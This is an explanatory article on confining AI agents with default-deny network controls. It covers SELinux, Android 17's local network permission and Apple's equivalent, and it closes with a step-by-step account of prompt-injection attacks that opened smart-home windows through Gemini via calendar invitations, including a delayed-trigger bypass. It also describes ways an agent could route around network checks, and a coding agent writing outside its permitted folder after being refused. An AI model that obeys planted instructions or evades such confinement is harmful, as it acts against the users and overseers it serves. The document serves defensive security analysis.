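# Per-process default-deny control of network access as a way to confine AI agents

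## Reference monitors, network grants and tool-using agents

Under per-process default-deny control of network access, an operating system refuses a program's connection to another machine unless a recorded permission, or grant, covers both the program and the destination. Engineers devised such controls for web servers, downloaded software and other programs that an intruder might take over. Developers now apply them to AI agents, meaning language models that can run commands, open web pages or send email. Examples of these controls include Android's local network permission and Sandlock, which checks the connect and send calls of an agent's commands on Linux.

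An agent has to connect to something before it can leak a private file over the network or tamper with a door lock or a company database, so a check on connections could prevent either kind of harm. How much it stops depends on how programs reach networks, and on some assumptions that suit older programs better than they suit agents.

### How a program reaches the network

A process, or running program, uses the network by requesting that the kernel, the core of the operating system, operate the hardware for it. These requests are called system calls, and the kernel can refuse them.

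The first call is usually `socket`, which creates an endpoint for communication. The next is often `connect`, which takes the address of another machine. According to the Linux Programmer's Manual page *CONNECT(2)*, the effect of `connect` depends on the kind of socket. On a stream socket, which most web and email traffic uses, it tries to make a connection. On a datagram socket, which sends separate messages, it only sets the default destination for later messages and the one address from which the socket will receive messages. A program can also skip `connect` on a datagram socket and state the destination in a `sendto` call, so a check on `connect` alone would miss that traffic.

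An address identifies a machine, and a port number identifies a service on it. Port 80 usually serves web pages, and port 53 usually serves name lookups. A destination prefix is a block of addresses that share their leading bits. In 192.168.0.0/16, the first 16 of 32 bits are fixed, which leaves 2^16, or 65,536, addresses. A /24 block holds 256. An internal network is the set of machines and services that other machines inside a home, company or research cluster can reach, but the public internet cannot reach directly. Homes and companies commonly give their machines addresses from blocks reserved for private use, so a prefix is a convenient way to describe an internal network.

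Traditional Unix could not deny network access to a single process. *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms*, a set of MIT lecture notes, lists this among the problems for which Unix had "no real answer". A firewall could block an address, but not for just one process.

Bernstein's *Disabling the network* proposes the simplest version of a per-process control, a single call that cuts a process off from the network. His example is an untrusted program that decompresses data from the network. After the call, any `socket`, `bind`, `connect` or `sendto` fails. The ban must be irrevocable, and every program the process later starts must inherit it, or else the process could escape by starting another.

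Bernstein makes exceptions for sockets that are already connected and for Unix-domain sockets, which link programs on the same machine through the file system. Both are sensible for a decompressor. But a hostile process could use a Unix-domain socket to send a message out through another local program that has network access. To the kernel, the connection would then come from that program.

### What makes a check trustworthy

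The standard test for such a check comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the new threat was a "malicious user" with a legitimate account, who could write and run any program.

The study's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson sets three requirements:

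- The monitor must be tamperproof. If the program under control can alter the check, the check is worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

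The HIS 635, a machine of the period, shows how the requirements work together. Its hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own region of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the supervisor of its operating system, GCOS III, and most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended. The system therefore did not always invoke the check. Anderson argues that if the supervisor itself counts as the monitor, then the monitor ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The system also failed to resist tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

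Anderson's account of the reference monitor assumes that the system has correctly identified its users and that communications between them and the machine are protected separately. The study also warns that computers in a network tended to accept messages from one another as valid, as they still do on many internal networks, on the "questionable basis" that the other computer was secure. A malicious user who controlled one machine might therefore compromise them all.

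*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is now better known as default deny, meaning that the system refuses anything not expressly allowed. The paper argues that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator leaves an entry off a list of what to allow, a legitimate request fails, someone complains, and the administrator fixes it. Leaving an entry off a list of what to forbid lets an illegitimate request succeed, and normal use may never reveal the error.

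A second principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object before allowing it. Saltzer and Schroeder draw two consequences that matter for networks. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An open connection reuses an earlier result in this way. If an administrator withdraws a grant while a program is connected, a system that checks only at `connect` will let the connection continue.

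### From system call to permission

SELinux, a security module for the Linux kernel, implements these ideas. The kernel calls the module at chosen points in its code, called hooks, and the module allows or denies the operation. *Networking in NSA Security-Enhanced Linux*, a Linux Journal article by the kernel developer James Morris, lists the hooks for sockets. The main ones map system calls to permissions as follows.

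| System call | What it does | SELinux permission |
|---|---|---|
| `socket` | creates an endpoint | create |
| `bind` | claims a local address and port | bind |
| `connect` | sets or contacts a remote address | connect |
| `listen` | waits for incoming connections | listen |
| `accept` | takes an incoming connection | accept |
| `send`, `sendto`, `sendmsg` | sends data | write |
| `recv`, `recvfrom`, `recvmsg` | receives data | read |

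The three sending calls require the same permission, which closes the gap that `sendto` would otherwise leave. The "connect" and "write" permissions in this table control whether a program may connect or write at all, but not to which destinations. To restrict destinations, SELinux labels addresses, ports and network cards, and checks outgoing packets against those labels at a point where the kernel can still tell which socket produced each packet.

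Morris demonstrates with a small program that sends a line of text to a server and reads it back. His policy lets the program exchange TCP traffic only with addresses in 10.3.1.0/24, and only through one network interface. The program works when the server is at 10.3.1.2. When Morris points it at 196.40.74.92, it times out, and the kernel logs the refusal with the process number, the program's file, the destination and the port. A connection to an allowed address also fails if it goes through a different interface.

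The grant is still slightly wider than it looks because, in the standard policy, the port Morris needed shares a label with other ports. Permission to use one covers them all until an administrator separates them. Morris also leaves out name lookups for brevity, though a real program would need them.

### The grant as a function

Leaving the labels aside, a network policy of this kind is a function with four inputs and two possible outputs:

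f(program, protocol, address, port) → allow or deny

Each grant lists a program, a protocol, a set of addresses and a set of ports. The function returns "allow" if at least one grant matches all four inputs. Otherwise it returns "deny", which is what makes the policy default deny.

For example, a home computer has a mail program and a backup program. Either might try to reach a mail server on the internet (203.0.113.10, port 993), a file server in the house (192.168.1.20, port 445) or the router's settings page (192.168.1.1, port 80). The owner records two grants. The mail program may use TCP to 203.0.113.10 on port 993, and the backup program may use TCP to any address in 192.168.1.0/24 on port 445.

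| | Mail server | File server | Router settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail program | allow | deny | deny |
| Backup program | deny | allow | deny |

The router's address is within the prefix granted to the backup program, so only the port restriction blocks access to it. If the owner had written "any port", an intruder who took over the backup program could open the router's settings page. Even the narrower grant covers machines the owner didn't anticipate. If a second file server joins the network next month at 192.168.1.35, the backup program can reach it immediately.

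Grants in real systems look much like this. A typical line in the documentation of TOMOYO Linux, another security module, is "allow_network TCP connect 202.221.179.11 80". The line belongs to a "domain", which records the chain of programs that led to the current one, so the same program can have different grants depending on what started it. An administrator can add conditions, such as the user's identity, and specify address ranges.

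TOMOYO Linux also has a procedure for finding out what to grant. The administrator first runs the program in a learning mode, which records every connection as a permission. The administrator then verifies the list in a permissive mode and switches to an enforcing mode, which refuses any connection not on the list. According to the documentation, some services answer from several addresses, and the list must contain all of them. The procedure works well for a program that does the same things every day, but it is less clear how useful it would be for a program, such as an AI agent, whose task changes with each request.

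In every system, the four inputs omit the contents of the message, the reason for sending it, the person or text that prompted the request, and what the destination will do with the message. Two old problems in computer security arise from these omissions.

### Leaks and borrowed authority

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote. The customer wants the service to do its job without passing the data to the service's owner. Restricting which files the service can open is not enough, because the service may leak the data through actions it is allowed to take.

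Lampson's best example is a service that leaks data through its bills. The owner of the service must receive a copy of each bill to get paid, and the service can encode data in the amount. If there are 1,024 plausible amounts, each bill can carry ten bits. Lampson thinks restricting the form of bills could hold the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that reducing it to zero would take much more drastic measures.

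He sorts the leaks by the kind of channel they use. Storage channels include a file that the owner reads later, and legitimate channels include the bill. Covert channels were never intended for communication. For example, a service can vary its load on the machine, and another program can read the pattern from the slowdown. An allowed network destination is a legitimate channel that can usually carry far more data than a bill. Even a name lookup can leak data, because the program chooses the name it sends.

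Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson dismisses it as impractical. He instead proposes a rule he calls transitivity. If a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must also be confined. This rule is hard to follow on a network, where the second program may run on a machine that the first machine's kernel does not control.

The other problem is the confused deputy, which Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the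 compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system identified the right program and applied the right rule, so it is hard to say which check went wrong. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given request. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

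Hardy prefers capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and authorise its use. Under that scheme, the user would have had to supply a token for the billing file, but had none. The MIT notes call the opposite arrangement ambient authority, where a process uses its privileges automatically whatever the occasion. Grants of the form f are ambient, because once the backup program is allowed to reach the file server, it may do so on anyone's behalf.

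### Agents as untrusted programs

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent built on a large language model (LLM): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is an executable program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that searches the web or runs a shell command.

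Their running example is a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The agent's runtime, which is ordinary software around the model, assembles a list of messages containing the request, some background about the user and descriptions of the tools. The model reads the list and produces text. If the text contains a tool call, meaning a request to run a named tool with stated arguments, the runtime runs the tool and appends the result to the list. The model then reads the longer list and produces more text, and the loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

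The model never opens a socket itself. The process that does so on its behalf may be the runtime, a command the runtime started, or a server on another machine. Everything the model reads, from the user's request to the text of a stranger's web page, arrives in the same list.

Prompt injection exploits that shared list. An attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The weather page might contain a line telling the agent to mail the user's calendar to some address. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a confused deputy "in the original sense", since a process with the user's authority uses it to carry out instructions from untrusted input. The comparison seems right, although an agent can be redirected to an entirely new task, while Hardy's compiler continued to compile.

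A misaligned agent pursues ends, or uses means, that its operators did not intend, even without an attacker. For example, an agent that cannot finish a task because a server refuses its request might find a password in a configuration file and log in to a different server. If everything it read was genuine, filtering planted instructions out of its input would not help.

The two cases also differ in which destinations are dangerous. An attacker who wants the user's calendar must get it sent somewhere he can read it. A misaligned agent may do damage on any machine it can reach, and an internal machine is often enough.

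Still, it makes sense to put both under the same control, because a reference monitor does not depend on why a program attempts a connection. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted because, they argue, models that resist manipulation look infeasible for the foreseeable future. They conclude that an agent's protections must hold even when the model is compromised. Li and colleagues point out that operating systems were developed on the assumption that a running program may be hostile, whereas agent software treats the model as a cooperative component.

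This rules out the easiest defence, writing the policy into the model's instructions. Li and colleagues find that such rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements. The model may not follow them, injected text can override them because the model receives both in the same input, and nobody can verify them because their effect depends on the workings of a neural network.

The check must be in ordinary code outside the model, but it is easy to put it in the wrong place. Pirch and colleagues leave coding agents out of their study, partly because they regard the execution environment of such systems as more tightly controlled. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found gaps in that control. Where network checks existed, they were in individual tools rather than on the whole process, so a shell command could bypass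 them. File checks could be bypassed in the same way. In all five runs with a real model and no attacker, Gemini CLI's agent used the shell to write outside its permitted folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused. A kernel check on every process the agent starts would at least cover shell commands as well as the agent's other tools.

The analogy with untrusted code is imperfect, however, because Bernstein's decompressor needs no network, whereas an agent is useful largely because it can reach other systems. Pirch and colleagues expect any practical permission system for agents to have the same problem as phones, where people tire of approval requests and grant too much.

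### Four assumptions

A per-process network check confines an agent only so far as four assumptions hold.

The first is that the program being checked is the one that makes the connection. This fails if the agent can get a helper, a neighbouring app or a remote service to connect on its behalf.

The destination must also identify the action. It nearly does for the backup program, since the file server does little besides store files. It doesn't when a single address serves both harmless and harmful requests, because f returns the same answer for each.

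Default-deny control also relies on the assumption that an allowed destination leads no further. Lampson's transitivity rule requires any untrusted program that a confined program calls to be confined as well, but here that confinement is assumed rather than enforced. If the agent may reach a machine that will forward requests or run commands, the agent can in effect reach whatever that machine can.

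Finally, someone must be able to write the grants in advance. An administrator can list what a mail program needs, but has to guess what an agent will need for a task that will arrive later in a single sentence. A generous guess also weakens the other three assumptions.

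## Android's local network permission

Android's local network permission applies this kind of check on a phone, and the owner decides which apps get access. For most of Android's history, the owner had no such choice. An app needed the `INTERNET` permission to use any network, and Android granted it at installation without asking the owner. According to Android Developers' *Local network permission*, that permission also let the app reach other devices on the local network, such as a printer, a camera or the router.

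Google restricted local network access mainly to protect privacy. Few households own the same set of devices, so an app that can list a household's devices can recognise the household later and work out where the phone is. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) also give a security reason. Home and workplace networks usually guard against outsiders but let the devices inside communicate freely, so malicious code on one device can collect data about the others or attack them. Anderson warned in 1972 about the same trust between neighbouring computers.

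In Android 16, developers could choose to try the restriction on their own apps, and it used an existing permission for nearby Wi-Fi devices. Huang then gave it its own permission in *New runtime permission ACCESS_LOCAL_NETWORK*. Android 17, which reached phones in 2026, enforces the restriction for every app that targets Android 17 or later. An app's target is the Android version its developer declares it was built for. Such an app cannot use the local network until the phone's owner grants access, usually by agreeing to a prompt.

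### Which traffic needs the grant

An app needs the permission to open a TCP connection to a device on the local network or to accept one from it. It also needs the permission to send or receive local UDP messages, including multicast and broadcast messages, which go to many devices at once and let apps discover what is on the network. Looking up a name that ends in `.local`, the usual suffix for devices that announce themselves by multicast, requires the permission too.

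Whether a destination counts as local depends on both its address and the network interface. Android Developers' *Local Network Definition* includes interfaces that can broadcast, such as Wi-Fi and Ethernet, and excludes mobile data and virtual private networks (VPNs). On an included interface, five blocks of IPv4 addresses count as local.

| Prefix | Usual purpose | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 192.168.0.0/16 | private networks, especially homes | 65,536 |
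| 172.16.0.0/12 | private networks | 1,048,576 |
| 10.0.0.0/8 | private networks, especially companies | 16,777,216 |
| 100.64.0.0/10 | addresses that internet providers share among customers | 4,194,304 |
| 169.254.0.0/16 | addresses that devices assign to themselves | 65,536 |

Multicast and broadcast addresses also count as local. For the newer IPv6 addresses, the definition depends mainly on how the phone is connected. It includes networks to which the phone has a direct route and "stub" networks such as Thread, a low-power radio network for home devices.

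These prefixes suit home networks well but some workplace networks less well, because a university or company may give its printers and servers public IPv4 addresses. The five blocks don't include those addresses, so an app without the permission could still reach those machines.

### Where the check sits

According to Android Developers, a blocked TCP connection typically times out, while a blocked UDP message usually fails with the error code EPERM ("operation not permitted"). The TCP timeout suggests that Android discards packets, because a permission check inside the `connect` call could refuse the connection immediately.

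The source code confirms this. The local network check is in a packet filter that runs each time a packet enters or leaves a socket. The filter is in a file of small programs that run inside the kernel, from the Android Open Source Project (2018), which added the check later. Other programs in the file run when an app calls `connect` or `sendmsg`, but in this version they always allow the call. Another runs when an app creates a socket, and it refuses any app that lacks the `INTERNET` permission.

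For each packet, the filter works as follows:

1. It finds the user ID, or UID, of the app that owns the socket. Android gives each app its own UID. If the socket has a tag that charges its traffic to a different UID, the filter uses that one.
2. If the UID belongs to the system, the packet passes this check.
3. The filter looks for the UID in a table of blocked apps. If it isn't there, the packet passes.
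4. The filter reads the other machine's address and port, and the protocol.
5. It looks these up, together with the network interface, in a table of local destinations. If the best match is an entry marked "disallowed", the filter drops the packet. Otherwise the packet passes.

In the notation of the function f, the result is "deny" exactly when

blocked(app) AND local(interface, protocol, address, port)

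The owner controls only the first term. The second is the same for every app on the phone, so the owner cannot use this permission to let an app reach the printer but not the camera.

The errors differ because of where the filter sits. When the kernel drops an outgoing UDP message, the sending call returns an error. When it drops the first packet of a TCP connection, the kernel's TCP code treats the packet as lost in transit and resends it until the attempt times out. A phone owner's log in *cast not working on release 2026062300*, a forum thread from June 2026, shows an EPERM error of the first kind. After the update to Android 17, the phone could not send the multicast message used to find televisions and speakers, although the owner had granted the relevant permissions. The owner suspected that the new permission was the cause.

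Android's filter checks its tables for every packet, so it can cut off an existing connection as soon as the system updates them. A system that checks only at `connect` lets an open connection continue after the owner withdraws the grant. Checking each packet also prevents an app from avoiding the filter by using `sendto` without `connect`.

The filter itself, however, allows traffic by default. Its first table stores apps that are subject to the restriction and lack the permission, according to the commit message for *bpf netd* in OmniROM, a community version of Android that keeps a copy of the source. If the system fails to list an app, the filter doesn't block it, and if the system fails to list a local network, any app can reach that network. Packets whose owner the kernel cannot identify also pass, because the code treats them as the system's own. Android's default deny therefore depends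 on other software listing what to forbid, which is the arrangement Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

The exemption for system UIDs has a similar drawback. Android's NsdManager lets an app ask a system service to search for devices. During the Android 16 trial, the restriction did not apply to these searches because they ran outside the app's process. Apps that use NsdManager now need the grant unless they go through a picker that the system controls. The packet filter alone could not have enforced this requirement, because the traffic came from a different program. As with Anderson's suspended checks, any system service that contacts devices for apps has to enforce the permission correctly itself.

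Because the filter identifies traffic by UID, the permission applies to a whole application rather than to a single process. An app can run several processes and include code from other companies, such as an advertising library, and all of it normally shares one UID. If the owner lets a lighting app find the lamps, an advertising library inside the app can find them too.

### A printer, a public server and a name lookup

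For example, a phone on a home Wi-Fi network has the address 192.168.1.50. The router at 192.168.1.1 is also the phone's DNS server, and a printer is at 192.168.1.30. An app tries to reach the printer, the router and a public server at 203.0.113.10.

Despite its unrelated title, OmniROM's *Merge "Join HandlerThread if BLE is not supported" into main* contains an early version of the code that fills the table of local destinations. Each entry is a string of 192 bits, with 32 for the interface, 128 for the address, 16 for the protocol and 16 for the port. IPv4 addresses are only 32 bits long, so Android puts a fixed 96-bit prefix in front of them. An entry may specify only the first part of the string, and when several entries match, Android uses the one that specifies the most bits.

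For this phone, Android adds an entry that blocks 192.168.0.0/16 on the Wi-Fi interface. This entry specifies 32 + 96 + 16 = 144 bits. Android also adds entries that allow UDP and TCP to 192.168.1.1 on port 53. These specify all 192 bits, so they take precedence over the block.

| Destination | Longest matching entry | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public server, TCP port 443 | none | works | works |
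| Printer, TCP port 631 | block, 144 bits | times out | works |
| Router, UDP port 53 (name lookup) | allow, 192 bits | works | works |
| Router, TCP port 80 (settings page) | block, 144 bits | times out | works |

With the grant, the app is no longer in the table of blocked apps, and the filter never looks at the destination.

For IPv4, the early code blocks only the private range that contains the phone's own address, which is narrower than the published definition. If the phone's address were in another range and the router also forwarded traffic to a network in 10.0.0.0/8, packets to that network would pass. The Android Developers documentation lists all five ranges without this condition, so a later version may block them all.

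### What the exceptions cost

The exception for name lookups is small but hard to avoid, because most apps could not find anything on the internet without it. It leaves one port on the router open to every app with internet access, and an app could use that port to exploit a flaw in the router's lookup software. Many routers also answer lookups for devices on their network, so an app might learn some of their names. An app can also use lookups to send data out of the home network.

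A web view, which is a browser window embedded in an app, uses the network under the app's UID, so it has local network access only if the app does. This prevents an app from getting around a refusal by loading the router's settings page in a web view. But once the owner grants access, Android allows it for every page the app displays, including pages written by strangers, and only the browser software can protect against a hostile page. Likewise, a person who wants to open the router's settings in a full browser must grant local access to the whole browser.

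Older apps are a larger exception. If an app targets Android 16 or earlier and has the `INTERNET` permission, Android 17 silently gives it local access. In the forum thread *nearby devices on by default to every app after android 17 update*, the owner of one updated phone found that apps such as WhatsApp and Signal had the setting "Allowed to keep app working". These apps could already reach the local network before the update. But developers can avoid the restriction for now by continuing to target Android 16 or earlier. CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the Android 17 Beta 1* (2026) expects the new target to become compulsory about a year later.

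The permission also belongs to a group called Nearby devices, which includes the Bluetooth permissions. If the owner has already granted one permission in the group, Android doesn't ask again before giving the app local network access. Someone who once let an app connect to a pair of headphones may therefore have given it access to the home network without being asked about networks. The two permissions carry similar tracking risks, but a file server on the network usually holds more data than a pair of headphones. Sharing the group also created a problem for developers, since an owner who had refused Bluetooth might never see a request for network access. Google solved this by resetting the count of refusals, which gives the app more chances to ask.

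The permission also does not cover loopback traffic, which never leaves the phone. Apps can contact one another this way at the address 127.0.0.1. If an app with the grant accepts commands there, an app without the grant could use it to contact the printer. Only the permitted app's packets would reach the filter, which makes this another case of Hardy's confused deputy. CommonsWare noticed that the first Android 17 beta appeared to add a separate loopback permission, presumably to stop code such as advertising libraries from communicating with other apps without the user's knowledge. A commenter in the forum thread on nearby devices wrote that Android 17 also blocks loopback traffic between user profiles, but claimed to have already found a bypass. The commenter recommended giving each profile its own isolated view of the network instead of relying on firewall rules.

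The VPN exception matters most for internal networks outside the home. A VPN carries traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a distant network, and the phone treats the tunnel as an additional network interface. Google's definition excludes that interface, so the permission doesn't cover a company network reached over a VPN. An app on an employee's phone needs the permission to reach a file server at 10.20.0.5 over the office Wi-Fi, but not to reach the same server from home through the company's VPN.

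The evidence for this is the documentation and users' experience, because the early source code has no test for VPN interfaces. The forum reply goes further than the documentation, reporting that Android ignores the permission whenever any app occupies the phone's VPN slot, and that the VPN app controls local access instead. A good VPN app would refuse local access to all apps, while a network monitoring app might allow it. This is plausible because, according to a source comment in the copy kept by AICP, another community version, the usual kind of VPN takes over all of the user's traffic. That would keep the apps' own packets off the Wi-Fi interface, where the blocking entries apply.

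### Choosing one device

Developers can avoid the prompt by letting the system find the device. In Help Net Security's *Android 17 second beta expands privacy controls*, Matthew McCullough, who manages Android's developer products at Google, says developers can either use "system-mediated device pickers" or explicitly request the permission.

An app using the picker specifies the kind of service it needs, such as a device that serves web pages. Android searches the network and shows the owner a list of the devices it found. When the owner selects one, Android gives the app that device's addresses, and the app can connect to them without the permission. The app never scans the network, so the other devices in the house stay hidden from it. The output switcher is a similar control for sending video to a television, and it also handles the connection.

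The picker is much closer to what default deny usually means for destinations. It opens one device that a person has just identified, whereas the ordinary grant opens millions of possible addresses. It also resembles the capabilities that Hardy preferred, because choosing a device both names it and authorises its use. An app that has received only the printer's address has no grant for the camera that it could be tricked into using.

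The picker still cannot control what the chosen device does. Android Developers describes the exemption as applying to the device's addresses, not a single service, so picking a file server for its photos may also expose its administration page. A home hub poses a greater risk because one address may control every lock and heater in the house. The picker also needs a person present to choose a device. Android Developers directs home automation apps, which need broad and lasting access, to the full permission.

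### Apple's version

Apple's *TN3179*, a technical note for developers, describes a similar control introduced in iOS 14 and macOS 15. The first time a program contacts the local network, the system asks the user for permission and records the answer. Incoming TCP connections need no permission, and neither does traffic from Apple's standard web view, so an embedded web page can reach local devices even when its host app cannot. On a Mac, the system tries to identify the "responsible code" behind each operation. If an app starts a helper program, the helper uses the app's permission, so the app can't bypass a denial simply by starting a helper. But macOS automatically allows local access to programs with administrator ("root") rights, to daemons (a type of background service), and to command-line tools run from Terminal or over a remote login, including any processes those tools start. A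 coding agent launched from Terminal would therefore reach the local network without a prompt, and so would each shell command it runs. The same agent packaged as an ordinary Mac app would normally need the user's permission.

Apple's exemption is understandable, since developers use command-line tools on local networks all day and a prompt for each one would be tiresome. But it assumes that the person who typed the command decides what happens next, which doesn't hold for agents.

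### An agent app on the phone

An assistant app might read its owner's email, search the web and carry out tasks. If it targets Android 17, lacks the local network permission and uses no VPN, it can reach almost nothing on the home network directly. An attacker might plant an instruction in an email to change the router's settings or copy files from the home server, but the packets would never leave the phone. The same applies if the agent tries something like this on its own initiative.

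The permission limits the agent's access to the local network, but it doesn't stop the agent from leaking the owner's email. The attacker's server has a public address, so it matches no entry in the table of local destinations. Denying the `INTERNET` permission would block the leak, but an agent needs that permission to search the web or to use a model on a remote server. Android doesn't offer a list of permitted websites to narrow it.

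An agent without the local network permission cannot collect files from a home server, so it cannot leak those files unless it gets them some other way. Once it has the permission, it can read files from a machine on the local network and send them to one outside it, and Android will check each connection separately.

Giving the agent a useful task in the house removes most of the protection. To dim a Wi-Fi lamp directly, for example, the agent needs either the picker or the full permission. The picker works for one lamp that the owner selects in advance, but it is a poor fit for an agent that is supposed to discover devices and decide which ones to use, so the developer will probably request the full permission. Once the owner grants it, the agent can also contact the router, the camera and the file server. The permission covers the whole app, including the tool that opens web pages, and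 it remains in place after the task is done unless the owner withdraws it.

A blocked TCP connection looks to the agent much like a printer that is switched off, and an agent that sees only a timeout may look for another way to print. For example, it could pass the document to the printer manufacturer's app. The packets would then carry that app's UID, and Android would check that app's grant instead of the agent's. Android provides a function that reports whether the local network rule caused the failure, and Google recommends it to browser developers. Agent developers would do well to use it too, because an agent that knows it lacks permission can ask the owner.

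An agent without Android's local network permission can still control many lamps, locks and heaters through the cloud. These devices take commands from their manufacturers' servers, and the agent connects only to those servers' public addresses, which the permission doesn't cover.

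## Hijacked Gemini assistants and smart-home devices

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used a calendar invitation to open the windows of an apartment through Google Home, Google's service for controlling household devices. *Invitation Is All You Need!* describes their attacks on the public versions of Google's Gemini assistants on the web, in the mobile app and in Google Assistant. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and homes.

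### How an invitation opened a window

A Gemini assistant consisted of several agents. One model, the orchestrator, responded to the user, planned the work and called specialised agents for Gmail, Calendar, Google Home and other services. The Calendar agent could list or delete meetings, for example, and the Home agent could switch appliances on and off.

Google had tried to stop text in one service from controlling another. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working context stayed private. But every agent returned its output to the orchestrator, and the attack used that path:

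1. The attacker sends the victim an invitation with instructions in its title. The attacker needs to know only the victim's email address.
2. The victim asks the assistant about upcoming meetings. The Calendar agent reads the titles and passes them to the orchestrator.
3. The planted instructions tell the assistant to wait until the victim's next ordinary reply. The delay matters because Google's protections stopped planted text from starting an unrelated agent immediately.
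4. The victim replies, the orchestrator calls the Home agent, and the window opens.

The invitation must first appear in the victim's calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The stricter settings would block invitations from many strangers, but Nassi and colleagues point out that a spouse, a colleague or a former friend may count as a known sender.

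### Fourteen scenarios

The study covers fourteen scenarios in five classes.

| Class | What the planted text does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | changes the assistant's answers in one session | abusive messages, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | enters the assistant's saved memory | disinformation |
| Tool misuse | misuses the agent that read it | deleting or adding meetings |
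| Automatic agent invocation | starts a different agent | opening windows, turning on a boiler, switching lights |
| Automatic app invocation | opens another app on the phone | downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video, leaking meetings, leaking emails, spreading a worm |

The researchers did not run every scenario themselves. For disinformation, they relied on another researcher's earlier attack. They inferred from their spam experiment that phishing would work, and from their email leak that a worm could spread.

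To rate the risks, they adapted a standard from the car industry. The impact of a scenario is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for the equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge and preparation that the attacker needs, and for how much the victim has to do. By the paper's definitions, the window attack scores

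(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

which is above the 2.4 required for "very likely". The impact is critical, because an open window could let someone photograph the victim at home, and a burglar could climb in. The overall risk is therefore critical too.

The researchers rated four scenarios critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. Ten of the fourteen (71%) are high or worse, although the abstract gives 73%. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and a successful demonstration doesn't show how often an attack would succeed.

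### Google's fixes and later attacks

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement printed with the study, Google says it then added or strengthened several defences, including user confirmation for sensitive operations such as device control, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google also reran the original attacks, with variations, against the new defences. The statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had already opened physical windows.

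Nassi and colleagues estimated how far their recommended defences would reduce the risk. They assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, advanced knowledge of AI, details of the defences and months of preparation. On these assumptions, the likelihood score, which is the average of six factors, falls to 7/6, or about 1.17. This is just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely", and no scenario remains above medium risk. But one more point on any factor except opportunity, which already has the maximum score of 3, would raise the average to 1.33 and return the window attack to high risk.

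Yair later attacked the improved assistant by planting text in messaging-app notifications. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Gemini refused the original delayed method every time. Yair then found a way to make a user's innocent reply count as consent to a hidden action. This restored most of the earlier effects, including control of windows, lights and a boiler. It also let him alter the assistant's long-term memory and schedule recurring actions, which he had failed to do before.

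Yair figured out how the new defence worked by trial and error, and reported the bypass to Google on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement. Google's defences were not identical to those rated in the study, but the assumption that a bypass would take months of work and a cluster of processors now looks optimistic.

Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that a better classifier blocked the new attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used them outside the research, and Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes such attacks in general as "exceedingly rare". In January 2026, however, Android Authority reported that the security firm Miggo had found another calendar attack that worked despite Google's earlier fixes. Google has since blocked it.

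### The route of one command

Unlike a classifier, which has to recognise each new attack, a network check can refuse a connection without identifying its purpose. This would make it a useful second defence if the command to open the window had to pass through it.

Nassi and colleagues did not test their attacks against Android's local network permission, name the makers of the devices, or describe the network route. The following analysis is based on how cloud-controlled devices usually work and uses invented addresses.

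The victim's phone is at 192.168.1.50 on the home network, and the controller for the window motor is at 192.168.1.40. Google's server is at 203.0.113.20, and the device maker's server is at 198.51.100.7.

1. When the owner installs the controller, it opens a connection to the maker's server and keeps it open. Home routers usually refuse connections from outside, but they let data return along a connection that a device inside has opened.
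2. The victim's reply goes from the Gemini app to Google's server. The model runs there, and it produces the call to the Home agent.
3. Google's server sends an "open" command to the maker's server. It uses the authority that the victim gave Google when linking the two accounts.
4. The maker's server sends the command down the connection that the controller opened in step 1, and the motor runs.

| Connection | Program that opens it | Does Android check it? |
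|---|---|---|
| Phone to Google | Gemini app | yes, and it passes because the address is public |
| Google to device maker | Google's server | no |
| Window controller to device maker | the controller's own software | no |

The Gemini app never sends a packet to 192.168.1.40 or any other local address, so it makes no difference whether the owner has granted it local network access. The window would still open if the victim replied to the assistant over mobile data from another city.

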